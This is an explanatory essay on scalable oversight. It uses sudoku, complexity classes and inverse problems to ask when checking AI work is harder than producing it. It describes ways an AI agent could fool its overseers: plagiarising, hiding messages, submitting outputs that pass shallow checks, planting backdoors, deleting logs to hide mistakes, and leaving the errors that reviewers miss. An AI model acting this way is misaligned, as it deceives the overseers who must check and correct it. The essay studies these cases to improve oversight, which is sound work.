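# When checking an AI's work is harder than producing it, explained through inverse problems

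## The basic ideas of checking, producing and inverse problems

Overseeing an AI system means judging its work or conduct to accept it, correct it or train the system to do better. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as monitoring what a system does and intervening when something calls for action. In one of its examples, a hospital's AI tool reads CT scans of the head and marks possible bleeding, clinicians act on the marks, and a senior radiologist audits the results.

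People who plan for oversight often assume that checking work is easier than doing it. If they are right, an overseer of modest ability can supervise a far more capable system, but if they are wrong, the overseer may need as much skill and time as the system, or more. Researchers call the resulting problem scalable oversight. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes it as supplying accurate training supervision on tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. Its example is a coding model that writes a large change to a program, which somebody then has to review.

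The coding model in that example is the generator, which produces the work, and the reviewer is the verifier, which checks it. Either may be a person or a model. The generator-verifier gap is the difference in difficulty, or in resources needed, between producing acceptable work and checking it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to the finding in psychology that people recognise a fact more easily than they recall it, and to the distinction in computer science between finding a solution and checking one. Researchers disagree about how widely checking is easier. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing one correct answer can be easier than judging an arbitrary one. The computer science distinction is exact, though, and can be explained with a newspaper puzzle.

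### Sudoku and the class NP

A sudoku is a nine-by-nine grid with some digits already in place. The solver fills in the rest so that every row, column and three-by-three block holds each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. Checking a finished grid takes a few minutes, because the checker only has to go through 27 rows, columns and blocks, plus the digits printed at the start. Solving the puzzle can take much longer. Williams (2026), in *When Natural Variables Are Not Enough*, counts 9⁸¹ ways to fill the cells, ignoring the rules and the clues. The rules eliminate most of these, but a solver may still have to explore many.

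A poorly chosen check can accept wrong answers, though. Williams describes a shortcut that students often suggest for checking a Sudoku grid: make sure every row, column and block adds up to 45. Every valid grid meets this condition, but so does a grid with a 5 in every cell, which is invalid because it repeats digits.

Computer scientists place sudoku in a large class of problems that they call NP. Stephen Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, defines the class by means of a "checking relation". Take a question with a yes-or-no answer, such as "can this grid be completed?". The question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. In symbols, there must be a quick test R and a fixed number k such that

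w is a "yes" case exactly when some y exists with |y| ≤ |w|ᵏ and R(w, y) true.

Here w is the problem, y is the evidence, and the bars stand for length. "Quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, which computer scientists call polynomial time. Cook calls y a certificate. The certificate for the sudoku question is a completed grid. The certificate for the question "is 8,633 a product of smaller whole numbers?" is the factor 89, because one division confirms that 89 × 97 = 8,633.

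The word is also used more broadly for any extra information that comes with an answer and makes it easy to check. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, John Cook (2024) explains that proving a large number is prime takes a lot of computation, but whoever has done it can provide a certificate that others can verify quickly. Some optimisation methods also supply proof that no better solution exists, so a phone can confirm what a powerful machine found. The overseer can also make checking easier by preparing for it. The AI researcher Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark. Similarly, a thorough set of tests spares a reviewer much tedious reading of code.

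P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly without help. The P versus NP question asks whether every problem in NP is also in P. Any verifier can be used as a slow generator, by testing one candidate after another until something passes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training language models, concludes that the difference between verifying and generating is the computation needed for this search, and that P versus NP asks whether the search can in general be avoided. Most complexity theorists believe that it cannot, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the field has regarded this counterpart as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

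Strictly speaking, this applies to sudokus on grids of n² by n² cells, where n can be arbitrarily large, and not to the newspaper puzzle, which has a fixed size. This general form of sudoku is NP-complete, so a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP.

Computer scientists define NP to contain only problems whose solutions are quick to check. If P and NP differ, then some of these problems cannot be solved quickly, but this doesn't tell an overseer whether a particular piece of AI work can be checked quickly. Stephen Cook makes a similar point about designing aircraft wings or composing music, where a fast method for NP problems would help only to the extent that someone could find an efficient way to recognise a good result. *Rubric Curriculum RL* adds that in creative work the verifier is an approximate judgment of quality, so using it to select outputs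 raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee a correct one.

Even a sudoku can be hard to check if the overseer asks whether a valid completed grid is the only solution. Takayuki Yato and Takahiro Seta proved that deciding whether another solution exists is NP-complete, as *Playing Games with Algorithms* reports. A second valid grid would immediately show that the first is not unique. If there is no second grid, there may be no short proof of that, since theorists doubt that the "no" cases of an NP-complete problem always have short proofs.

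### Forward maps and inverse problems

The puzzle-setter's worry, that a different answer might fit equally well, is also a central concern in the mathematics of inverse problems. A standard example is the hospital's CT scanner, which sends X-rays through the body along many lines and records how much each beam weakens. Denser tissue weakens a beam more, so each reading is in effect a sum of densities along one line. If we already knew the density at every point, we could calculate all the readings. This calculation is called the forward problem, and the rule that turns the cause (the tissue) into the observation (the readings) is called the forward map.

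The hospital has the readings and wants the tissue. Recovering a cause from its observed effects is an inverse problem. Schönlieb and Shumaylov (2025), in *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems*, write the relationship as

y = Au + n,

where u is the unknown image, A is the forward map, n is the noise in the measurement and y is what the scanner records. The forward problem takes u and computes y. The inverse problem takes y and tries to get back to u.

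Mathematicians judge such problems by three conditions that carry the name of Jacques Hadamard, who wrote about them in 1902:

- A solution exists.
- There is only one solution.
- The solution depends continuously on the data, so that a small enough change in the data makes only a small change in the solution.

A problem that meets all three is well-posed, and a problem that fails any of them is ill-posed. (The history is less tidy than the name suggests. Hadamard stressed continuity only in later work, and *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2009) credits the complete three-part wording to another author.)

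*Inverse Problems in Asteroseismology* (2018) illustrates the first two conditions with the example of drawing a straight line through some points. With several scattered points, usually no line passes through all of them, so no solution exists. With a single point, infinitely many lines pass through it, so the solution is not unique. A blurred photograph is a better example for continuity. Blurring almost erases fine detail, and reversing the blur magnifies any small errors in that detail. This effect is called instability.

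CT scanning can run into all three troubles. Noise can produce readings that no body could give. Inverting the readings magnifies errors. And if the scanner takes too few measurements, perhaps to limit the patient's exposure to radiation, different bodies can give the same readings. For example, suppose a slice of tissue consists of four cells in a square, and the beams run only across and down. If the top-left and bottom-right cells are dense, every beam meets exactly one dense cell. The same is true if the top-right and bottom-left cells are dense instead, so the readings can't distinguish the two arrangements.

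### What one equation settles and what it leaves open

A still smaller example shows how much an overseer can learn from an ill-posed problem. Suppose that there are two unknown numbers, neither of them negative, and that the only observation is their sum:

x₁ + x₂ = 10.

Suppose we observe only that two non-negative numbers, x₁ and x₂, add up to 10. They could be 3 and 7, 6 and 4, or 0 and 10. The feasible set is all the causes that fit an observation within its error. Here, with no error, it is every non-negative pair that adds up to 10. Because x₁ could be anything from 0 to 10, the problem has non-uniqueness, which statisticians call non-identifiability. Neither a better method of calculation nor a thousand measurements of the sum would determine x₁ from the sum alone. As Qiu (2026) explains in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*, if two causes produce the same observation,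 the observation cannot distinguish them, and any method that picks one must use other information, such as a prior, which is an assumption about which causes are more likely.

We can still answer some questions from the equation. In every pair in the feasible set, the sum exceeds 8 and at least one number is 5 or more, although we can't tell which one. We can answer a question about the cause when the answer is the same for every member of the feasible set, even if the members differ in every other way.

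Measurement error changes which questions pass this test. If the reading of 10 could be off by up to 1 in either direction, the true sum is between 9 and 11, so it still exceeds 8. But both numbers could be 4.5, so we can no longer be certain that one of them is at least 5. If the reading could be off by up to 3, the sum could be as low as 7, so we can't be certain that it exceeds 8 either.

This matters for oversight because an overseer rarely needs to know everything about a cause. Suppose that an AI agent deletes a log file. It may have been clumsily trying to free up disk space or trying to hide a mistake, and the deletion alone does not show which. Either way, the agent had the means to delete the file, and an overseer can act on that when deciding whether to restrict its access. To decide whether to trust the agent, however, the overseer needs to know its motive. *Validity, Reliability,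 and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes the general point that data can determine a forecast without determining the explanation behind it.

### Finding a cause and testing a proposed one

Testing a proposed cause is usually much simpler than finding one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. The tester runs the forward map on the proposed cause and compares the prediction with the observation, so nobody has to run the map backwards. The difference between the prediction and the observation is called the residual. For the pair 4 and 7, the forward map gives 11. The observation was 10, so the residual is 1, which rules the pair out if the measurement is exact. With a scan, a computer can take a proposed image, calculate the readings it would produce and subtract them from the real ones.

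A large residual shows that either the proposed cause or the forward map is wrong, but a small one shows only that the cause belongs to the feasible set. The pairs (3, 7) and (6, 4) both have a residual of zero, and at most one of them is the true pair. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), which treats drawing conclusions from a language model's outputs as an inverse problem, similarly warns that accurate fitted values do not certify a stable inverse.

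To show that a cause is the only one that fits, you have to rule out the others. Williams does this for sudoku by searching for a valid grid that differs from the known solution in as many places as possible. If the greatest possible difference is zero, the solution is unique. This requires a new search through the possible grids, which is much more work than checking that the known solution is valid.

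An AI system's explanation of its own work is a proposed cause in this sense. Suppose a coding model reports that it rewrote a function to make it faster. A reviewer can work out what that motive would have led to and compare it with the actual change. If the new function is slower, that counts against the explanation. If it is faster, the result is consistent with the explanation, but also with every other motive that would have led to the same code.

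The sudoku and the equation are also hard in different ways. The clues of a very large sudoku with a single solution determine every cell, but solving it may take an impossibly long time, so a faster machine helps. No amount of computing will extract x₁ from the equation without further information.

### Questions about the work and questions about what lies behind it

An overseer often judges work by properties of the work itself, such as whether the grid obeys the rules, whether each step of the proof follows from earlier ones, or whether the program returns the right output on a given input. In each case the overseer applies a known rule to an object they already have, which resembles running a map forward.

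Other questions are about what caused the work, such as what the system was trying to achieve or how it reached its answer. To answer them, the overseer has to treat the work as an observation and reason back to its cause. This resembles solving an inverse problem, so the same difficulties are likely, and there are already signs of them. Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that several explanations of a model's inner workings can fit the same data equally well.

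The two kinds of question are not always easy to separate. When the senior radiologist checks a mark on a head scan, she is checking the AI's work, but whether the mark is correct depends on the patient's brain, which she, like the AI, sees only through the scan.

The mathematics may also not fully carry over to overseeing AI. In *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences*, Li (2026) applies Hadamard's conditions to research on people and societies, and cautions that physical problems are well behaved largely because of laws such as the conservation of energy, which have no social equivalent. Physicists know how tissue weakens an X-ray, but nobody has a comparable law that leads from an AI system's aims to its behaviour. For now, it is therefore a hypothesis that judging work by its own properties is like running a map forward, and that asking what lies behind the work is like inverting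 a map. What follows tests this hypothesis against the questions that overseers ask, beginning with cases in which producing the work is easier than checking it.

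## Cases where producing is cheaper than checking

### The case that checking is easier

Jan Leike made a well-known argument that checking is generally easier than producing while working at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) proposes that AI systems do most alignment research while people concentrate on evaluating it. This saves effort only if evaluating the research takes less work than doing it, so Leike gives examples from other fields. Football fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Employers spend far less time judging an employee's work than the employee spends doing it, and Leike reasons that promotions and dismissals would otherwise be close to random.

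Leike's figures come from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that had two committees judge the same papers independently. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. The committees still made the same decision on 77% of papers. That agreement rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625). Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. Leike limits his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

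He also gives exceptions. Signing your name is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than judging whether a string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. People who buy dietary supplements would need a laboratory to find out what is in the pills.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, takes a similar view, according to John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. Wentworth attributes to him the slogan that verification is easier than generation, and suspects he believes something stronger, that checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth thinks this is badly wrong. He expects that if he researched his keyboard or refrigerator in depth, he would find a defect he would gladly have paid to avoid but hadn't known to look for. This counts against the stronger claim but not the slogan, because a buyer who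 overlooks a fault in a refrigerator would still find it much harder to build one.

### A program that halts

Wentworth disputed the general claim that checking is easier than producing in an earlier post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He argues that people get this intuition from NP problems, which are easy to check by definition, and gives an example from outside NP.

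A program halts if it eventually finishes instead of running for ever. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts. Suppose a checker were always right. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker's answer is "halts", the program loops for ever, and if the answer is "runs for ever", it stops. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so a perfect checker can't exist.

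This reversal is peculiar because the generator has to produce only one program, and can pick the simplest, while the checker has to handle all of them. Anybody can see that the "hello" program halts, so the theorem doesn't show that the program the generator would naturally produce is hard to check. Much of the comment thread under the post is about whether this makes the example irrelevant to overseeing AI.

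### Sending work back, confirming flaws and rerunning the generator

One commenter compares Wentworth's example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A twelve-inch pile is easy to make and easy to check. Checking a pile barely over six inches would take very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller one. In the same way, an overseer who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and halts only if it finds one. The overseer can tell the generator to try again instead of working out whether a contradiction exists. For the simplest cases, another commenter suggests accepting only programs with no loops and no functions that call themselves.

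Such a rule also makes the overseer send back good work, because most useful programs contain loops. Sending work back is a good policy if enough of the work an overseer needs can be done in an easily checked form, but we can't infer from the halting problem whether that is true of AI research or large pieces of software.

The commenter with the sand pile also argues that flaws are easy to confirm once someone points them out. Finding a security hole in a large program may take weeks. But if a second AI system finds it, the overseer only has to check the claim, and if the reasoning is too hard to follow, the system can demonstrate the hole by breaking in. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) relies on the same idea in its example, where a model names the faulty line and an input that triggers the fault. The reviewer can then confirm the fault far more easily than they could have found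 it.

A third participant in the thread objects that confirming flaws one at a time never shows that none are left. The overseer can fix each reported problem and ask for the next, but when the reports stop, the overseer can't tell whether the program is sound or the assistant has missed something. Leike acknowledges in his talk that the assistant might not find every bug.

Wentworth also doubts that flaws are always easy to confirm. He argues that if people couldn't recognise some flaws even when shown them, they would mostly fail to notice such cases, so the lack of known examples is very weak evidence that they are rare. The commenter replies that researchers could look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and compare how many they find of each. The commenter also looked at some entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in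 innocent-looking code, and found them fairly easy to recognise once explained. This is some evidence for the optimists, but people invented these tricks for a competition, and a more capable system might find different ones.

A more technical reply is that checking can't be harder than producing if the checker may use any valid system of proof. For a yes-or-no question, the generator might run an algorithm A that finds a proof of "yes" whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. The checker can ignore the generator's output and run A again. If A finds a proof, the answer is yes, and the checker has done no more work than the generator.

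The argument is valid but of little use to an overseer, because rerunning A takes as much work as the original task, so delegating saves nothing. The argument also assumes that the generator and the checker start from the same question, such as "does this particular program halt?". Wentworth's generator instead chooses its own program, one whose answer it already knows. A commenter on Wentworth's later post about Christiano explains the advantage: the producer can stay within a part of the subject they understand well, while the checker has to deal with anything that arrives.

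### Adversaries and claims about every input

Wentworth replies that the sand pile example leaves out adversaries. A checker has to be right on every input, and a hostile generator will search for inputs that the checker gets wrong. Asking for another attempt doesn't help if the overseer has already been fooled. Wentworth also disputes the everyday examples, saying that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. He says that writing a secure program takes less effort than establishing that an existing one has no holes.

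His critic agrees that verifying arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. The attacker can put all their effort into one hiding place, while the defender has to search everywhere. But the critic thinks delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of catching each planted flaw, independently of the others. Somebody who plants ten flaws over the years has only a 3% chance of getting them all through (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03), which would deter a contractor with a reputation to protect. But the first flaw has a 70% chance of getting through, and there may be no second review if it lets an AI system take control of the computers it runs on.

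Leike concedes part of this in his 2022 essay. Somebody who controls only the random numbers used in training a model can plant a backdoor in it, meaning hidden behaviour that a secret signal sets off. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible would see nothing wrong in the training code. Leike also considers code that reviewers dare not run because it might attack the system they run it on. He writes that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than discovering a hidden flaw in it. If so, producing is easier than checking in a kind of work that Leike, the leading optimist, hopes to delegate.

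Flaws can also become hard to find without any hostile intent. Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute argue that optimisation pressure concentrates an AI agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model makes two kinds of mistake equally often. Reviewers catch 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second, and training discourages whatever they catch. The first kind soon becomes rare while the second persists, so reviewers see fewer mistakes even though they haven't become any better at finding the ones that remain.

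The concern is greatest for what *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, now at Anthropic, is more optimistic about alignment than ever before, but he writes that his colleagues made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite devoting much of their 2025 oversight research to them. He adds that many current methods depend on people being able to read and understand what models produce.

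### Two primes and their product

Another commenter on Wentworth's first post suggests replacing the halting program with a semiprime, the product of two primes. This is a better example for oversight because it involves a single, ordinary piece of work.

Suppose an overseer asks for a semiprime. The generator picks two primes, 101 and 103, and multiplies them to get 10,403. The overseer sees only the product and has to check that it is a semiprime. The obvious method is to divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until a prime goes in exactly, which happens at the twenty-sixth prime, 101. The overseer then checks that the other factor, 103, is prime by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and 7. Checking the number this way takes 30 divisions, while producing it took one multiplication.

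If the generator also supplies 101 and 103, the overseer multiplies them once and tests each for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and 7. The factors are a certificate, as 89 was for 8,633. Here they save the overseer only some arithmetic, but they save far more work when the numbers are large. A computer can multiply two thousand-digit primes in a fraction of a second, and can quickly test whether a number of that size is prime. But nobody knows a practical way to recover the two primes from their product on an ordinary computer, or a much faster way to recognise a semiprime without its factors. Quick tests show that the product is not prime, but not how many primes were multiplied to make it. If a careless or dishonest generator multiplied three large primes instead of two, the overseer would have no practical way to tell without the factors.

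A semiprime is therefore hard to check on its own but easy to check when its factors are supplied. A commenter makes the same distinction for programs. No general method can decide whether a program computes a given function, but checking a written proof that it does is routine, and people call both tasks verification.

The example also shows why the argument about rerunning the generator fails. If the overseer repeats the generator's procedure, they pick two primes of their own and get a different semiprime, which gives them no information about the first. They would need the generator's random choices to repeat exactly what it did. Another participant in the thread points out that if the generator used N random bits, the checker has up to 2ᴺ possibilities to try. Each extra bit takes the generator one more coin toss and doubles the number of possibilities for the checker.

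### The informed oversight problem

In 2016, alignment researchers were discussing the same difficulty as a problem of how to reward an AI system for good work. Christiano called it the informed oversight problem, and *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) states it formally. An overseer, B, is training an agent, A. The agent produces a piece of work, y, and B gives it a reward, B(y), which the agent tries to maximize. B cares about the value of the work, U(y), so B(y) has to be an estimate of U(y).

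If A can't predict where B's estimates will be too high or too low, its best strategy is to produce work of real value. But if A knows something about y that B doesn't, it may be able to find work that B will overrate. This can happen even when B is more intelligent than A, because A may have had thoughts while producing y that never occurred to B.

Plagiarism is one of Christiano's examples. An agent whose job is to write original stories might take an obscure one and change the names. The agent knows which story it copied, but even an overseer who is a far better critic would have to compare the submitted story with everything the agent could have read to find the copying.

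Jessicat gives another example, a sudoku with many solutions. The agent solves the whole puzzle but hands in only part of the grid, and the overseer wants to know whether that part belongs to a complete solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions they find won't match the agent's part, so they have to search for one that does. If the agent had handed in the full grid, the overseer could have quickly checked its rows, columns and blocks.

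In a toy model of the problem, a function O turns any string of 80 bits (zeros and ones) into a string of 256 bits with no visible pattern. The only way to find an input that gives a particular output is to try inputs one by one. Jessicat suggests using SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that behaves much like O. The overseer chooses ten bits, x, and asks for an output of O that begins with them.

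- An honest agent tries one input after another until the output begins with x. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible beginnings, so this takes about 1,024 queries to O on average.
- A dishonest agent writes down x and adds 246 random bits. The result is worthless, because it is almost certain that no input to O produces it. But it took only one attempt, and it passes the simple test of whether it begins with x.
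- To expose the fake by brute force, the overseer has to try all 2⁸⁰ inputs, or about 10²⁴. At a billion queries a second, this would take some 38 million years.

Greater intelligence doesn't help the overseer here, since O has no pattern to discover. But an honest agent can help without extra work by handing over the input it found. The overseer runs O once on that input and compares the result. The overseer can reject any answer that comes without an input, so the advice to send unclear work back works here.

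It fails in another of jessicat's examples, where the overseer wants a string that O does *not* produce from any short input of a certain form. An honest agent tosses a coin 256 times and submits the result. A dishonest agent picks an input of that form, runs O on it and submits the output, which looks just as random. The honest agent has no way to prove its honesty. The only short proof available is the input the dishonest agent used, which would show that it cheated, and the dishonest agent has every reason to keep that input secret.

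Plagiarism resembles this second example. Finding the original story would prove that the agent copied it, but no comparable document could prove that a story wasn't copied. Hidden messages pose the same problem. Jessicat imagines an overseer who wants cat pictures without hidden messages but can't tell which pictures contain them. The overseer has to give both kinds the same reward, and so either rewards hidden messages or fails to reward clean pictures.

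Jessicat considers two remedies. The agent could generate its string in a provably random way, but this doesn't carry over well to other tasks. The overseer could look at the agent's thinking as well as its output, but would then need some understanding of how the agent thinks. Later proposals include debates between models and proofs attached to the work.

In all of these examples, the overseer's question depends on a fact about how the work was made, which the generator knows but doesn't pass on with the work. This also explains Leike's exceptions. The person who signs knows who held the pen, the person who encrypts the picture has the original and the key, and the manufacturer of the supplement knows what went into it. A missing fact matters only if the question depends on it, and generators nearly always know things that they don't pass on. Someone who solves a sudoku, for example, may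 keep their method secret, but a checker who has the finished grid doesn't need it.

Checking such work resembles an inverse problem. Producing the work is like running a forward map, from the primes to their product or from the input to the output of O, and the overseer has to go backwards. For a semiprime the obstacle is purely computational, because a number has only one set of prime factors and a fast enough computer would find them. For a perfectly forged signature the obstacle is non-uniqueness. The ink on the page is the same whoever wrote it, so no amount of computing will identify the writer.

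### Slow checks with other causes

Not every slow check fits this explanation. Wei also lists tasks whose solutions take longer to check than to propose. An essay may take longer to fact-check than to write, and Wei cites Brandolini's law, the saying that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. Anybody can propose a new diet in a sentence, such as eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

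The essay fits the explanation if the writer looked up every fact and left out the references. Adding them would spare the fact-checker most of the searching, though someone would still have to read the sources. But if the writer made the facts up, there are no references to add. The essay was quick to write because the writer skipped the research, which the fact-checker now has to do. Strictly speaking, this isn't a reversal, because the generator-verifier gap is the difference between the effort of checking work and the effort of producing *acceptable* work. To produce an essay with no false statements, the writer would have had to check the facts too.

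The proposer of the diet isn't withholding anything either, because nobody knows whether it works until somebody runs a trial. They could hit on a beneficial diet by luck, and then producing it would have taken less work than checking it. Asking them how they came up with it wouldn't help, because the overseer needs new evidence about the world.

Wei also describes tasks that take about as much time to check as to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and following somebody else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. In the addition, the checker has all the information needed, both the numbers and the rule, but no shortcut that saves much work.

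These differences in cost affect which abilities AI systems acquire. Wei proposes what he calls verifier's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He names five properties that help:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution;
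- the check can rank solutions by how good they are, and not only pass or fail them.

Wei's example of a task with all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of a fixed size. A program can immediately test any proposed arrangement and measure the outer hexagon. Wei states the law as a proportion but measures neither quantity, so it is better read as a rule of thumb. It still suggests that AI systems will improve fastest at work that overseers can already check, and that training will be least reliable for the work where overseers most need help.

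Wentworth's later exchange with his commenters adds two cases in which the generator doesn't have the missing information either. In the first, a hundred workers each build one part of an expensive product that can be launched only once and fails if any part is faulty. When it fails, a worker who did their best on a backup connector may still not know whether their part was to blame. In the second, a customer pays a contractor for a large piece of code and wants to verify that it does the right thing. Software can check programs against a formal specification, but Wentworth says that writing the specification takes at least as much work as writing the code, and that he often doesn't understand what he wants well enough to write it. Even if the contractor handed over every note and draft, the customer would still have to decide what the program was supposed to do.

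## Sorting the questions an overseer asks about one piece of work

An overseer's first step is to split "is this work good?" into separate questions. Two customers might both ask whether a program's code is good, even though one doesn't know what the program should do and the other can't tell whether it has a security hole.

Splitting a verdict into parts can help even when all the parts are of the same kind. In *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, twelve language models each tried three times to write code that reproduces a known experiment. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when judged on whether the code was correct, but scores on 14 separate requirements showed that the models had been improving since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so poor that a checker would have had nothing to grade, which made the task itself look impossible to verify. All 14 requirements concern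 the code, but an overseer may also have questions about the user, the future and the AI system, which need other methods.

### One code change and six questions

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an AI agent to "make the product pages load faster". The agent submits a change to the shop's code, along with a log of the commands it ran and the comments it wrote while working. The change adds a cache, so the server keeps a copy of each finished page and shows it to visitors for an hour before building a new one. A programmer at the shop, acting as overseer, might ask six questions about this work.

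| Question | What the overseer has | What the question is about | Forward map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the change pass the tests? | The code and the tests | The test results | Running the tests on the code |
| Does it do what the owner wanted? | The request and the code | The owner's wishes | How the owner turns wishes into a request |
| Is it free of flaws on every input? | The code, and its results on some inputs | Its results on all inputs | Running the code on an input |
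| Did the agent copy it? | The code and the log | Where the code came from | How the agent turns a source into code |
| Was it the agent's best effort? | The code and the log | The agent's ability and effort | How ability and effort produce work |
| Why did the agent choose this design? | The code and the log | The agent's reasons | How reasons lead to a design |

The question about tests concerns a property of the output, while answering the question about flaws requires a claim about all inputs. The questions about copying, effort and reasons concern what caused the work. The question about the owner's wishes is a mixture, and part of it belongs to a fourth kind, questions about future consequences.

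Only facts about the cause require inversion in the strict sense of reasoning from effects back to causes. *Lecture note on inverse problems and reconstruction methods* (2024) uses this sense, which is more helpful here. *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* uses a looser one, calling two problems inverse to each other if stating either one requires some knowledge of the other, so which of them is "direct" is arbitrary.

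### Passing the tests and doing what the owner wanted

The overseer can find out whether the change passes the tests by running them. How informative a pass is depends on the tests, but the overseer doesn't have to reason backwards to get the result.

Code can pass its tests and still be unwanted. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined code changes that AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote for a benchmark of real software problems. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would, so the figure doesn't measure the best they could have done. Work that the user would have welcomed can also fail the tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that developers often write tests to confirm one specific change,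 and these tests can be too strict for other good solutions.

Whether the change does what the owner wanted depends on what the owner meant, whether the code does that, and whether it brings the result the owner hoped for. Working out what the owner meant is an inverse problem, but the cause to recover is in the owner's mind, not in the agent. An owner who doesn't care if prices are an hour out of date and one who would be furious about it could both type the same six-word request, so the overseer can't tell from the request alone whether the cache is acceptable. The same difficulty would arise if a human contractor had done the work.

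In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers found it hard to judge how explicit their instructions had to be. One had to tell the agent to write in Python, even though that seemed obvious. When an agent's plans kept missing the point, another developer would give up and write the central piece of code to show the agent what to do.

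The overseer can usually ask the owner, and it is best to ask early. Großmann (*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, 2026) observes that "intention" can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. Unless somebody fixes the meaning beforehand, people can describe almost any bad result as unintended. If the owner says now that prices must always be current, the overseer can check the code against that rule, but if the owner says so only after a customer complains, it is hard to know whether the owner originally wanted it.

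### Flaws on every input

When the overseer asks whether the code is free of flaws, the forward map is the code itself, which the overseer has in full and can run on any input. But there are too many inputs to test them all. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and testing every one at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that one failure is enough to refute the claim that the code is flawless. Successful tests don't confirm that claim unless they cover every possible input.

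A proof can cover all the inputs at once, but no method finds one for every correct program. Rice's theorem (1953) extends the halting result to every property of what programs compute, provided some programs have it and others don't. No tool can therefore determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever show one customer's page to another. Gumbau Mezquita stresses that the theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text. A simple tool can check, for example, whether the cache code contains a loop.

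An overseer looking for a failure can use any input that produces a bad output. The search resembles an inverse problem because it works backward from output to input, but the overseer doesn't have to find out which input actually occurred. Having many inputs that fit therefore makes the search easier, whereas with the equation x₁ + x₂ = 10, having many pairs that fit was the whole difficulty.

People often assume that code that passes its tests will work on every input. Many of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One argued that nobody would need to read the code if people could guarantee that the specification and tests captured everything the product's designers wanted. That may be true, but to give that guarantee, people would have to answer the questions of what the owner wants and whether the code is correct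 on every input.

### Future consequences

The owner presumably wants faster pages because they might increase sales. Predicting sales from the change goes from cause to effect, so it is a forward problem, but it can still be very hard. *A tutorial on the Bayesian statistical approach to inverse problems* (Waqar, Patel and Simon, 2023) says that forward problems tend to have a single, stable answer, with exceptions such as chaotic systems, where a tiny difference at the start can lead to a very different future. The shop's difficulties are more basic, because nobody knows the exact rule that connects page speed to what customers buy, and sales also depend on future events, such as a competitor cutting its prices.

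Großmann gives an example in which even a perfect inspection of the work would fail. An AI system helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind, which is harmless as far as anybody knows. Later, a new pathogen emerges that relies on a similar interaction, and the same work becomes useful for causing harm. Neither the work nor the system that produced it contained the fact needed to foresee this.

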